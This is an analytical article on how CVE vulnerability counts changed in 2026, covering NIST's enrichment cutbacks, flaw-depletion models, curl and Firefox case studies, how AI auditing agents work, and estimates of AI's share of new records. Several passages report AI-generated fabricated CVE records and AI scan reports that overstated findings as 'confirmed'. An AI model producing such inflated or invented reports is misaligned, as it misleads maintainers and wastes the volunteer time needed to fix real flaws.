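The number of records changed for OpenSSL and the kernel. When NIST changed the NVD's rules on 15 April 2026, every record stayed in the database, but many lost the added details that researchers use to sort and count them.

Submissions of CVE records rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST's backlog had been growing since early 2024. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the catalogue gained 48,150. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, NIST labels new records outside its priority groups "lowest priority", and it has marked the whole backlog from before March 2026 "not scheduled". Anyone can email NIST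 to ask for a particular record to go back into the queue.

None of the three factors in the identity moved, because the flaws, the discoveries and the records are all still there. The policy affects a fourth factor that appears when a researcher uses the NVD to match records to programs:

**counted = recorded × share matched to a product**

Automated matching depends on the list of affected products that enrichment adds. The new priorities favour critical and heavily used software, so the share of records matched will probably be higher for popular programs than for obscure ones. Suppose popular and obscure packages have 300 records each, and NIST enriches 80% of the records for the popular packages and 10% of those for the obscure ones. A study that relies on NVD product lists would count 240 vulnerabilities in the popular group and 30 in the obscure group. It would report an eightfold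 difference between groups with the same number of records, and would probably attribute the difference to popularity.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Obscure software will seem to get safer after the spring of 2026 only because data entry for it has stopped. The backlog also left records from 2024 and 2025 incomplete, so there is no clean cutoff date.

Changes in the recording rules also affect severity scores. NIST used to score every record itself, even when the CNA had already done so, which gave researchers scores from a single source. It no longer does this routinely, so more of the scores will come from CNAs, which are often the makers of the software. The kernel team refuses to give scores. Mondoo reports that 85% of the kernel's 2025 records had none, and that across all software the share without a score rose from 3.3% in January 2025 to 19.6% in December. Many studies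 and security teams look only at vulnerabilities that score 7 or higher, which excludes every unscored record, however serious the flaw.

This limits research. Przymus and colleagues, for example, studied whether severe kernel flaws were fixed sooner than mild ones and found almost no connection. But only 58% of their 6,464 CVE records had a severity score, and only 31% did for 6.12, the newest kernel branch in the study. Their result may well be right, but it depends on the scored records being typical of the rest. That assumption will be harder to defend in later studies because NIST now chooses which records to enrich by their importance.

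A record can also describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that 54 were AI fabrications, which had still reached the NVD. Such records add to the count with no latent flaw behind them, so the identity holds only after they are removed.

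Researchers can avoid part of the problem by reading the CVE catalogue directly instead of the NVD. The kernel's records, for example, list the affected files and versions in machine-readable form. But a study then depends on how carefully each CNA fills in its records, and some leave out even the product's name. Large vendors with security staff probably do this better than volunteers with one small package, so the results may still be biased toward popular software.

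## Does heavy scrutiny use up the supply of flaws?

Fixing a flaw leaves one fewer to find. If a program's flaws eventually run out, the most closely examined software should end up with the fewest new CVE records, and the link between popularity and vulnerability counts should fade or reverse. If they don't run out, new records will keep appearing for popular programs as long as people keep examining them.

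Fixing flaws doesn't always shrink the supply, because developers add new ones as they write code. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, developers add 10 a year, and searchers find and fix 10% of the hidden ones each year. The total stays at 100. Then the searchers work harder and find 30% a year.

| Year after the change | Found during the year | Hidden at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 |
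| 1 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 24 | 66 |
| 3 | 20 | 56 |
| 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Long run | 10 | 33 |

The program ends up with a third as many hidden flaws, but people still find 10 a year. In the long run, the number of flaws found each year depends on how fast developers add them, and extra searching raises that number only for a while. OpenSSL's records roughly followed this pattern after Heartbleed. A heavily scrutinized program can therefore have the fewest new records only if its developers also add few new flaws.

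### Evidence from before AI

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, doubted that finding flaws makes software noticeably safer. In his 2005 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, he looked for a fall in the rate of discovery as products aged and found no clear evidence of one. If a product has a very large number of flaws, fixing one hardly reduces the chance that an attacker will find another. But publishing the flaw helps attackers target everyone who hasn't installed the fix.

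*Milk or Wine*, a study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, found some depletion a year later in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' careful security reviews. The study covered 15 versions over seven and a half years. About 61% of the lines in the latest version were unchanged from the first, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there from the start. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time, but the decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Because the study tracked old flaws separately, new code couldn't hide the decline, but part of the decline may have come from people losing interest in old code.

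A broader comparison, *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011), found little sign of a slowdown in newly published vulnerabilities. It covered 17 widely used packages, including Windows XP, Firefox 2 and the Apache 2 web server, using National Vulnerability Database records up to January 2009. Firefox 2 had a new published vulnerability about every five days, Windows XP every nine and Apache 2 every 41. For 12 of the 17 packages, the running total rose in a roughly straight line from the release date. Schryen took this as support for Rescorla's view that the rate of discovery stays constant over long periods. He found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source packages in how their vulnerabilities were disclosed, so public code didn't appear to run out of flaws any sooner.

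The straight lines don't prove that the supply of flaws wasn't shrinking. Schryen measured calendar time rather than search effort, and several of the packages had been out for only two to four years. If flaws were getting harder to find while more people looked for them, the rate of discovery could have stayed steady.

### Why the next flaw costs more

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran two fuzzing tools on nearly 300 open-source programs for their 2020 paper, *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in about half the time, but each additional bug found in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines. In one of their illustrations, each new bug found within 24 hours takes twice as many machines as the last.

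The effort needed rises this way because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers each of a program's 10 easiest flaws, one in 10,000 triggers each of the next 10, one in 100,000 triggers each of the 10 after that, and so on. Every tenfold increase in testing then finds about 10 more flaws. The effort-based model described earlier treats all flaws as equally easy to find, so its curve soon levels off at the total number of flaws. When difficulty varies this much, the curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and nobody can tell from its shape how many flaws remain.

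If searchers' total effort grows by a constant factor each year, discoveries can continue at a steady rate even while the easy flaws disappear. This could reconcile Schryen's results with those from OpenBSD.

The effort needed to find a flaw also depends on the method. Suppose a flaw appears only when the input contains one particular eight-byte value. A fuzzer that guesses at random has about one chance in 18 billion billion of hitting that value on each try, while someone reading the code can see it. A new method can therefore find many flaws in software even after an older method has found nearly all the flaws it can.

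### Estimating what remains from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, one search finds a of them, and an independent second search finds b. The first search found a fraction a/N of all the flaws, so it should also have found about that fraction of the second search's b flaws. The number in common, m, is therefore about ab/N, which gives:

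**N ≈ ab / m**

If the two searches find 40 and 50 flaws with 10 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. Together they find 80 different flaws, so about 120 remain. Because so few flaws are shared, chance can change the estimate a lot. Seven shared flaws would have given 286, and 13 would have given 154.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. If some flaws are easier to find than others, both searches tend to find the easy ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, each with an 80% chance of turning up in any search, and 100 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each search finds about 50 flaws (40 easy and 10 hard), and about 33 are common to both. The formula gives 76, about half of the true 150. If the searches specialise in different kinds of flaw, the overlap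 is too small and the estimate is too high. A fuzzer and an expert on permissions might have no findings in common, in which case the estimate would be infinite.

The rediscovery rate is the share of one search's flaws that somebody else also finds. In the example of 40 and 50 flaws, it is 10/40, or 25%. A low rate suggests a large supply, which is why Rescorla's argument depended on rediscovery being very rare. Ozment disagreed because he found that different people did tend to find the same flaws in OpenBSD.

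Later studies found low but not negligible rates of rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits, or working attacks, for flaws that the public didn't know about. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, published the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. The rates may differ because people who build attacks prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice. Neither rate is enough to calculate the total number of flaws, because nobody knows how much searching went on during the year.

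AI auditing will probably increase rediscovery, since many people now give the same code to the same few models. In November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent a long list of findings to the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that someone else would probably have found the same flaws if Anthropic hadn't. If such searches find mostly the same flaws, that would be weak evidence that few remain, because similar models are likely to miss the same ones.

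### curl in 2026

Stenberg estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations. The program is small, with about 176,000 lines of code, and people have examined it for decades with fuzzers, scanners and paid audits. If scrutiny uses up the flaws in any program, it should have done so in curl.

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access scanned curl and sent the project a report on 6 May, which Stenberg describes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours' work his team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs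 and found no vulnerabilities caused by memory errors.

This looked like depletion, because three other AI tools had already examined curl over the previous eight to ten months. They had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that new problems were slowly becoming harder to find because his team had fixed so many. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he thought AI tools in general found far more flaws than traditional code analysers did.

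The rest of the year's record looks very different. The table uses the release notes on Stenberg's blog, and the March figure is the difference between the project's running totals.

| curl release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities published | Weeks since previous release | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | 7 January | 6 | 9 | 0.7 |
| 8.19.0 | 11 March | 4 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 | 7 | 1.1 |
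| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 22 | 6 | 3.7 |

These add up to 67 published vulnerabilities in just over nine months. Judging by the numbering in curl's own list, the project published about 13 a year from 2023 to 2025, so this is five times its usual yearly number. The previous record was 24, in 2016, when an audit contributed to the total. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities, some of them not yet published.

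September's figure is low mostly because the maintainers were exhausted and accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg explains the pause in a post on the same page as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Reports held back over the summer probably added to October's total. Together, the last two releases had 31 vulnerabilities in 16 weeks, or about 1.9 a week, compared with 2.3 a week in the period that ended in June. Discovery had therefore slowed only a little, if at all, since the Mythos scan.

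Most of the 18 vulnerabilities published in June were probably in the code when Mythos scanned it seven weeks earlier. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* dates one of them to March 2001. Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that AISLE, a company that sells AI code auditing, found six of the 18. Mythos found one, so its short list in May was a poor guide to how many flaws remained.

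Other searches also had widely varying results. In early June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. By Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 June, the curl team had confirmed only one of them as a vulnerability. AISLE had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities by October, more than anyone else. It credited 24 CVE numbers to a single audit and announced that 18 of them were coming out that day, apparently in the October release. Stenberg wrote that AISLE's tools had a team of skilled people behind them.

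#### The first severe flaw in three years

Stenberg noted in May that the project had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one, CVE-2026-92392, using the company's new OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects for flaws.

The flaw affects uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. A malicious server can interrupt an upload in a way that makes curl end the transfer but keep a pointer, the address of its data in memory. The program then frees that memory for other uses. When curl later closes down, it downloads more data from the server into the same memory, follows the old pointer and can run code the server supplied.

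An attacker would need the victim to upload about 135 kilobytes to the malicious server and would need to know how that copy of curl arranges its memory. In a post on the same page as *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg judged a crash more likely than a successful takeover, so his team rated the flaw high rather than critical. He didn't say when the mistake was introduced. If it was already in the code in May, the Mythos scan missed it, even though the scan had covered HTTP/2, according to the report.

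#### What did run out

Severe flaws have become much rarer in curl. The project lists 11 high-severity vulnerabilities for 2016, four each for 2017 and 2018, two for 2019, and one each for 2021 and 2023. It had listed one for 2026 by mid-October, despite far more searching than in 2016. The project assigns these ratings itself and may have changed its standards, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large fall.

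The kinds of flaw have also changed. Vulnerabilities that the project marks as probably preventable by a memory-safe language made up 11 of the 24 in 2016 (46%), but 14 of the 81 confirmed by November 2026 (17%). Fuzzing is especially good at finding memory errors, so two decades of it may have removed many of them. AI tools could also explain part of the difference, because they compare code with its comments and with network protocol rules, and so find more logic errors than fuzzers do.

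The remaining flaws were mostly old. In his 2025 post *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg reported that curl's vulnerabilities had been in the code for an average of about eight years before someone found them. One of October's vulnerabilities had been there since 2003, according to curl's vulnerability data.

These ages allow a rough estimate of how many flaws were hidden. If flaws are introduced as fast as they are found, the number hidden equals the number found each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay hidden. At 13 discoveries a year and eight years each, curl would have had about 100 hidden flaws before the AI searches began. The 81 confirmed in 2026 would be most of them, and discovery should have slowed sharply by the autumn. It hadn't, so 100 was probably too low. The eight-year average leaves out flaws that nobody had found, which are likely to be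 the oldest and hardest to find. Searchers may also have increased their effort enough to hide a slowdown.

The best sign that a slowdown may be near came in November, when OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single email and the team confirmed five (11%), all of low severity. The team classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, up from about 43% of reports earlier in the year. It judged that three others were not bugs and one was completely wrong.

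But the maintainers had also raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and now treat more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. In the identity, this lowers the share recorded. If curl's yearly number falls in 2027, part of the drop will be due to the stricter standard, even if the code still has as many of the same flaws. Curl has already published about 1.3 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, at least three times the rough figures given earlier for the Linux kernel and SQLite.

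Fixing flaws can also lead people to find more. Stenberg reports that whenever curl publishes vulnerabilities, many researchers give them to AI models and ask the models to find similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. So in the short run, each discovery makes others easier, which the simple model of a shrinking supply leaves out.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla reported many more vulnerabilities found with the same model. Its engineers began using Anthropic's models to examine Firefox early in 2026, and Firefox 148 fixed 22 security flaws found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos. Mozilla later rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

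Mozilla has paid outsiders to report security flaws in Firefox since 2004 and fuzzes its code constantly. Even so, one new method found 271 flaws, more than the number of CVE records for Firefox in the first half of 2026. Mozilla often groups many memory errors found by its own team under a single CVE number, so the 271 flaws produce far fewer records.

Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that the flaws had survived because skilled people's time was scarce. It also argued that defenders could eventually find nearly all flaws because the number is finite. That is harder to conclude, since a tool that finds many flaws may still miss others, as the Mythos scan of curl did.

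### Why one scan found 271 flaws and another found one

Size explains much of the difference between Firefox and curl. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl's 178,000 lines of code. At that rate, Firefox's more than 20 million lines would yield about 110. The actual count for Firefox is about two and a half times that, a gap small enough for several other causes to explain, especially since the rate for curl is based on a single flaw.

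Three AI tools had already found many of curl's easier flaws before Mythos arrived, while Firefox's engineers had been working with Anthropic's models for only a few months. One person ran the curl scan and sent the project a report, whereas Mozilla's own engineers spent weeks searching their code and could test each candidate finding. AISLE's later results suggest that an effort like Mozilla's on curl would have found more than one flaw.

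A browser also runs code from every website a person visits, so a stranger can often trigger a memory error in it directly. By contrast, many of curl's remaining bugs appear only with combinations of options that Stenberg considers unlikely in real use, and his team often does not classify them as vulnerabilities.

The depletion of flaws explains only part of the difference between the two scans. Even in curl, where decades of scrutiny had removed most of the severe flaws that earlier methods could find, new methods were still finding dozens of minor flaws and an occasional serious one.

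## How much has AI code auditing raised the number of flaws found?

The AI tools that searched curl and Firefox for flaws are agents, which are language models connected to ordinary software tools. An agent can open files, run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. This lets it test a suspected flaw on the running program, which a chatbot that only reads pasted code cannot do.

### How an AI audit works

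Most audits follow similar steps. The operator puts a copy of the source code in an isolated environment and tells the agent what counts as a vulnerability. The agent ranks the files by how likely they are to contain one. Files that handle data from strangers or check passwords rank near the top, and a file of menu text near the bottom. A large audit may use a separate agent for each promising file, with hundreds working at once.

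Each agent reads its file, follows the links to other parts of the program and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. Suppose a photo-sharing program's code for deleting albums checks that the user owns the album, but its code for renaming them doesn't. The hypothesis is that any user can rename anyone's album. To test it, the agent builds and starts the program, creates two test accounts and tries to rename one account's album from the other. If the name changes, the hypothesis is correct. If it doesn't, there is probably a check somewhere else, and the agent moves on.

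Agents that work separately often report the same flaw, because many files may rely on one faulty piece of code. The system therefore groups reports that a single fix would resolve, much as the CVE rules do. Each remaining candidate finding goes to a checker, often a new agent that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning and is told to disprove the claim. In careful audits, a person reviews the findings that pass this check before anyone contacts the maintainers.

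The checker matters because most candidates can be wrong. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real. If the checker accepts 90% of the real candidates and 10% of the false ones, it accepts 90 of each, so half of its output is wrong. If it accepts only 1% of the false ones, its output is 90 real candidates and nine false ones, so about 91% is right.

That higher standard is easiest to reach for memory errors, because standard tools can detect when a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Logic errors have no such automatic test, because confirming one requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow. The developers of the photo program, for example, may have wanted people to rename each other's albums. Three of the findings that curl's developers rejected in May had this problem.

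### What each method misses

| Method | How it looks for flaws | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Compares code with a set of rules, without running it | Known kinds of mistake, quickly and across a whole program | Logic errors and flaws that appear only when the program runs |
| Fuzzing | Runs the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs | Memory errors and other mistakes that cause a crash | Flaws that cause no crash, and code that random inputs rarely reach |
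| AI audit | Reads the code, guesses at a flaw and tests the guess | Code that doesn't do what its developers intended | Flaws in files the agent never opens, and flaws that depend on exact timing or on many distant parts of a program |

A static analyser would probably miss the album flaw, because every line is valid and no general rule covers who may rename an album. A fuzzer would probably miss it too, because nothing crashes. An AI agent can notice that two similar pieces of code differ, or read in the manual that only owners may change an album.

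Static analysis gives the same warnings every time, but an AI agent may look in different places on each run. If it has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw in one run, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of finding it. If the chance is 0.1%, 20 runs have only a 2% chance. More runs therefore find more flaws, but each additional flaw costs more to find, as in fuzzing. More runs don't help with flaws that the model can't recognise.

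The methods can also be combined. An agent can write a fuzzing program for code that has none, or start from a static analyser's warnings. Mozilla built on its existing fuzzing setup to search Firefox for flaws with Anthropic's models, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

### How quickly the models improved

CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measures part of what an auditing agent has to do. It contains 1,507 flaws already found and fixed in 188 open-source projects. A model receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the fixed one. The best models of early 2025 succeeded on under 20% of the flaws, and the best models of 2026 on over 85%.

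CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, so it tests whether the model can locate and prove a flaw that it knows is there. Finding an unknown flaw is harder, since the agent also has to work out where to look. But the improvement still matters for real audits. If an agent could prove 85% of its correct suspicions, up from 20%, its confirmed findings would more than quadruple, even if it had become no better at noticing problems.

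The benchmark's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, so they are mostly memory errors of the kind fuzzers find. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles logic errors. The fixes are also public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

### The totals for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery. Google counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that counts records in the CVE catalogue by publication date, has 4,275 for January and 12,252 for August. Google's count more than doubled, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled.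 The growth rates probably differ because the two groups date or select flaws differently.

The table shows Epoch AI's monthly totals since April next to a forecast Gamblin made in early May in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026).

| Month of 2026 | CVE records | Of these, high or critical severity | Total forecast in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | (already known) |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 5,326 |
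| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 5,498 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 5,761 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 5,499 |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 5,736 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 5,784 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 5,593 |

November's total was three times the forecast and more than four times the monthly average for 2025. The share of records with a high or critical score also rose, from 41% in 2025 to 46% in November, so minor flaws don't account for the increase.

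Growth slowed in the autumn. The total rose by between 22% and 26% a month from July to September, by 14% in October and by 1% in November. High and critical records fell by 6% in November, though some of that month's 1,493 unscored records may get a high score later. One flat month doesn't show that discovery has levelled off. The total fell in November 2025, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, warns that a dip in published records often means people were on holiday or ill.

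#### Large vendors and projects

Epoch AI also tracks 21 notable organizations separately, to exclude noisy submissions from less reputable sources. They are 17 major vendors, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, and four open-source projects: Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. Before 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, these organizations' highest monthly total was about 490 records of high or critical severity. They published about 1,550 in June, a little over three times that peak, and about 2,500 in July, the latest month in the analysis, or five times the peak. Epoch AI first calculated that June's total was over 3.5 times the peak, before revisions to the severity data raised the peak from about 440 to about 490.

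The increase was much smaller across all the organizations that issue records. They issued 5,421 high and critical records in July, 1.9 times the earlier peak of 2,926 in March. So through July, high and critical records grew fastest at the makers of widely used software.

#### Forecasts

In February, FIRST predicted about 59,427 records for the year, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000, which the catalogue passed in September. Late that month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported more than 67,000 records so far, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, cited a projection of 96,000 for the year. The catalogue passed 96,000 in November.

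Epoch AI's monthly totals for 2026 added up to about 109,300 vulnerability records by 5 December. If records keep appearing at November's rate, the year's total will be about 124,000, above the top of the range FIRST forecast in February.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

AI contributed little to the growth from January to April. The catalogue gained about 4,300 more records than in the same months of 2025, and Gamblin found that two organizations had increased their output by almost exactly that amount. GitHub went from 785 records to 4,313 and VulnCheck from 26 to 837, while increases and decreases elsewhere roughly cancelled out. GitHub was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that had never had one, and VulnCheck was numbering flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Gamblin estimated that AI had found less than 1% of the flaws in the new records.

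Gamblin also reported that records were running 46% above the February forecast. That overstates the growth, because the forecast he used for January to April was lower than the actual total for those months in 2025. The increase over 2025 was 27%. He also gave the original full-year forecast as 43,757, well below the 59,427 that FIRST published.

Some of GitHub's growth did come from new reports. In Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub said the company received four times as many vulnerability reports from January to March as in the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting a little more than doubled, so the average reporter sent in nearly twice as many reports. The number of projects they reported on also more than doubled, and no one reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the reports.

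AI may be why many of the new people reporting flaws started, so their growing number is not necessarily a separate explanation for the increase. Someone who could not have found a flaw by hand in 2024 can now run an AI agent to look for one. Epoch AI thinks part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, and news about AI discoveries probably created much of that interest.

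#### The rise since May

Renumbering old flaws can't easily explain the increase in records after April. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck together to publish about 10,800 records from May to December, or 1,350 a month. November alone had about 12,200 more records than an average month from January to April.

The timing fits AI much better. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos in April. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and began a similar partner programme on 7 May. Records grew every month from then on. A delay of weeks or months is expected, because developers usually need time to confirm and fix a flaw before they publish it. But the timing is only circumstantial evidence, since March's total was already 34% higher than February's. Epoch AI notes that people were using Mythos before its announcement, but GitHub's renumbering was probably a larger cause of that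 rise.

Vendors give more direct evidence because they know how they found their own flaws. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI for the surge, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft sells AI security tools, so it has a reason to credit AI. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier.

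Fixes to the Linux kernel's older code have risen roughly threefold. This count doesn't depend on CVE numbers, so it shows that people really are finding many more bugs, at least in the kernel.

#### Flaws with a known AI finder

Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, tried to count AI's discoveries individually. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries and counted 1,061. That is 3% of the roughly 34,900 records published in the first half of 2026. Even if nobody would have found any of these flaws without AI, they would explain only about 9% of the increase over the first half of 2025.

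Garrity's count is a minimum. CVE records have no standard field to show that AI found a flaw, as Google's analysts point out, so the count misses flaws that researchers found with AI but reported only under their own names. The main tools were also available for at most three months of the period the count covers. If AI found half of the flaws that Microsoft and Oracle fixed in July, those two updates alone would nearly match Garrity's total.

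In July, Garrity judged that claims about AI-assisted discovery were "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", partly because Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of findings since May. Anthropic has since added to the ledger (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, his colleague Josh Bressers named AI-assisted searching as the main cause of the year's increase.

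#### More numbering authorities

The number of published CVE records grew partly because the CVE Program let more organizations issue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks. These new authorities raise the total when they number flaws that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, but not when they take over work from existing authorities. MITRE's output fell by 29% in the first four months of 2026, which Gamblin attributes to the more than 400 authorities that now number flaws in their own products. Patchstack's output of WordPress plugin records fell by 43%.

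When an authority changes its rules, the number of flaws it reports can rise sharply, as the Linux kernel's tenfold jump in 2024 showed. But such a change normally affects only one organization. It would be a strange coincidence if Microsoft and Oracle had both changed their rules in the same summer that kernel developers began fixing three times as many bugs.

#### False reports

AI has also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. The curl project stopped paying bounties through HackerOne after low-quality and AI-assisted reports overwhelmed its volunteers, and HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty programme, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

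False reports inflate some figures much more than others. GitHub's fourfold rise, for example, was in the number of reports. If the share of valid reports fell from 40% to 20%, the number of real flaws would only have doubled. CVE records are inflated less because somebody usually confirms a flaw before it gets a number, but JFrog still found 54 fabricated records.

False reports may even reduce the number of records. Maintainers who spend their week rejecting invented flaws have less time to confirm real ones.

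#### Flaws that AI has found but nobody has recorded

AI auditing now produces candidate flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its work with about 50 partners, that progress used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found and is now limited by how fast they can be verified, disclosed and fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 candidate findings but only 733 CVE numbers and advisories. Many of those candidates may be false or duplicates, and others have not been checked yet.

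Google's analysts add that cloud companies often fix flaws that AI finds in their own services without requesting a CVE number, since customers have nothing to install. AI has therefore raised the share of flaws that are found but probably lowered the share of found flaws that are recorded. If so, the number of flaws found has grown by more than the number of records.

#### A rough estimate

From January to November 2026, the catalogue gained about 63,700 more records than in the same months of 2025. If GitHub and VulnCheck kept adding extra records at the rate of the first four months, about 1,085 a month, they would account for roughly 12,000 of the increase. That would leave about 52,000, or four-fifths. AI auditing is the only known cause that looks large enough to explain most of the remainder, though other causes must have contributed something.

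After the same deduction, November's total was still about four times the monthly average for 2025. A fourfold rise in recorded discoveries, mostly because of AI, is a reasonable but rough estimate for late 2026. It assumes that GitHub and VulnCheck didn't speed up their renumbering, and it uses each record's publication date as the date of discovery. AI's share of discoveries could also be larger than the increase suggests, since some people who used to search by hand now use agents to find flaws they would have found anyway.

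### Are the flaws AI finds more serious?

Google's analysts found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of all other flaws. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) breaks down both groups by Google's own risk ratings for January to August 2026.

| Risk rating | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
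|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium | about 3% | about 3% |

The AI group had far fewer low-risk flaws, but both groups had about the same share of flaws rated above medium (the remainder after subtracting the low and medium shares).

Google thinks much of this difference reflects where researchers point their agents. Researchers tend to choose critical infrastructure and code that guards important permissions, where flaws are serious. A human team with the same targets might find a similar mixture. Publicity may add to the difference, because a company has more reason to announce that its AI found a dangerous flaw than a trivial one, and unannounced flaws are counted in the other group.

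### Do attackers use them?

Of the 1,061 flaws on Garrity's combined list, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks. He compared this with a general rate of 1.4% for the first half of 2026 and concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to attract attackers than others.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The general rate divides the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited by the number of records published in those six months. Many of the 495 had been public for much longer, while most of the AI-found flaws were probably only a few months old. Only about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, about 0.6% of the half-year's records, so 1.3% could be high for flaws as recent as the AI-found ones.

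Fourteen attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The rate will probably also rise, because attacks often come to light long after a flaw is published. The median delay was 80 days for flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026.

The overall share of vulnerabilities that are attacked also depends heavily on who counts. Google observed attacks on 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. The figure from VulnCheck, which collects reports of attacks from many other organizations, is about six times higher.

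Both sources' counts of exploited flaws have grown more slowly than CVE records. VulnCheck listed 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while records grew by 45%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, while monthly disclosures doubled. When a vendor finds and fixes a flaw before anyone else notices it, the flaw adds to the CVE count, but attackers can use it only against people who haven't installed the fix.

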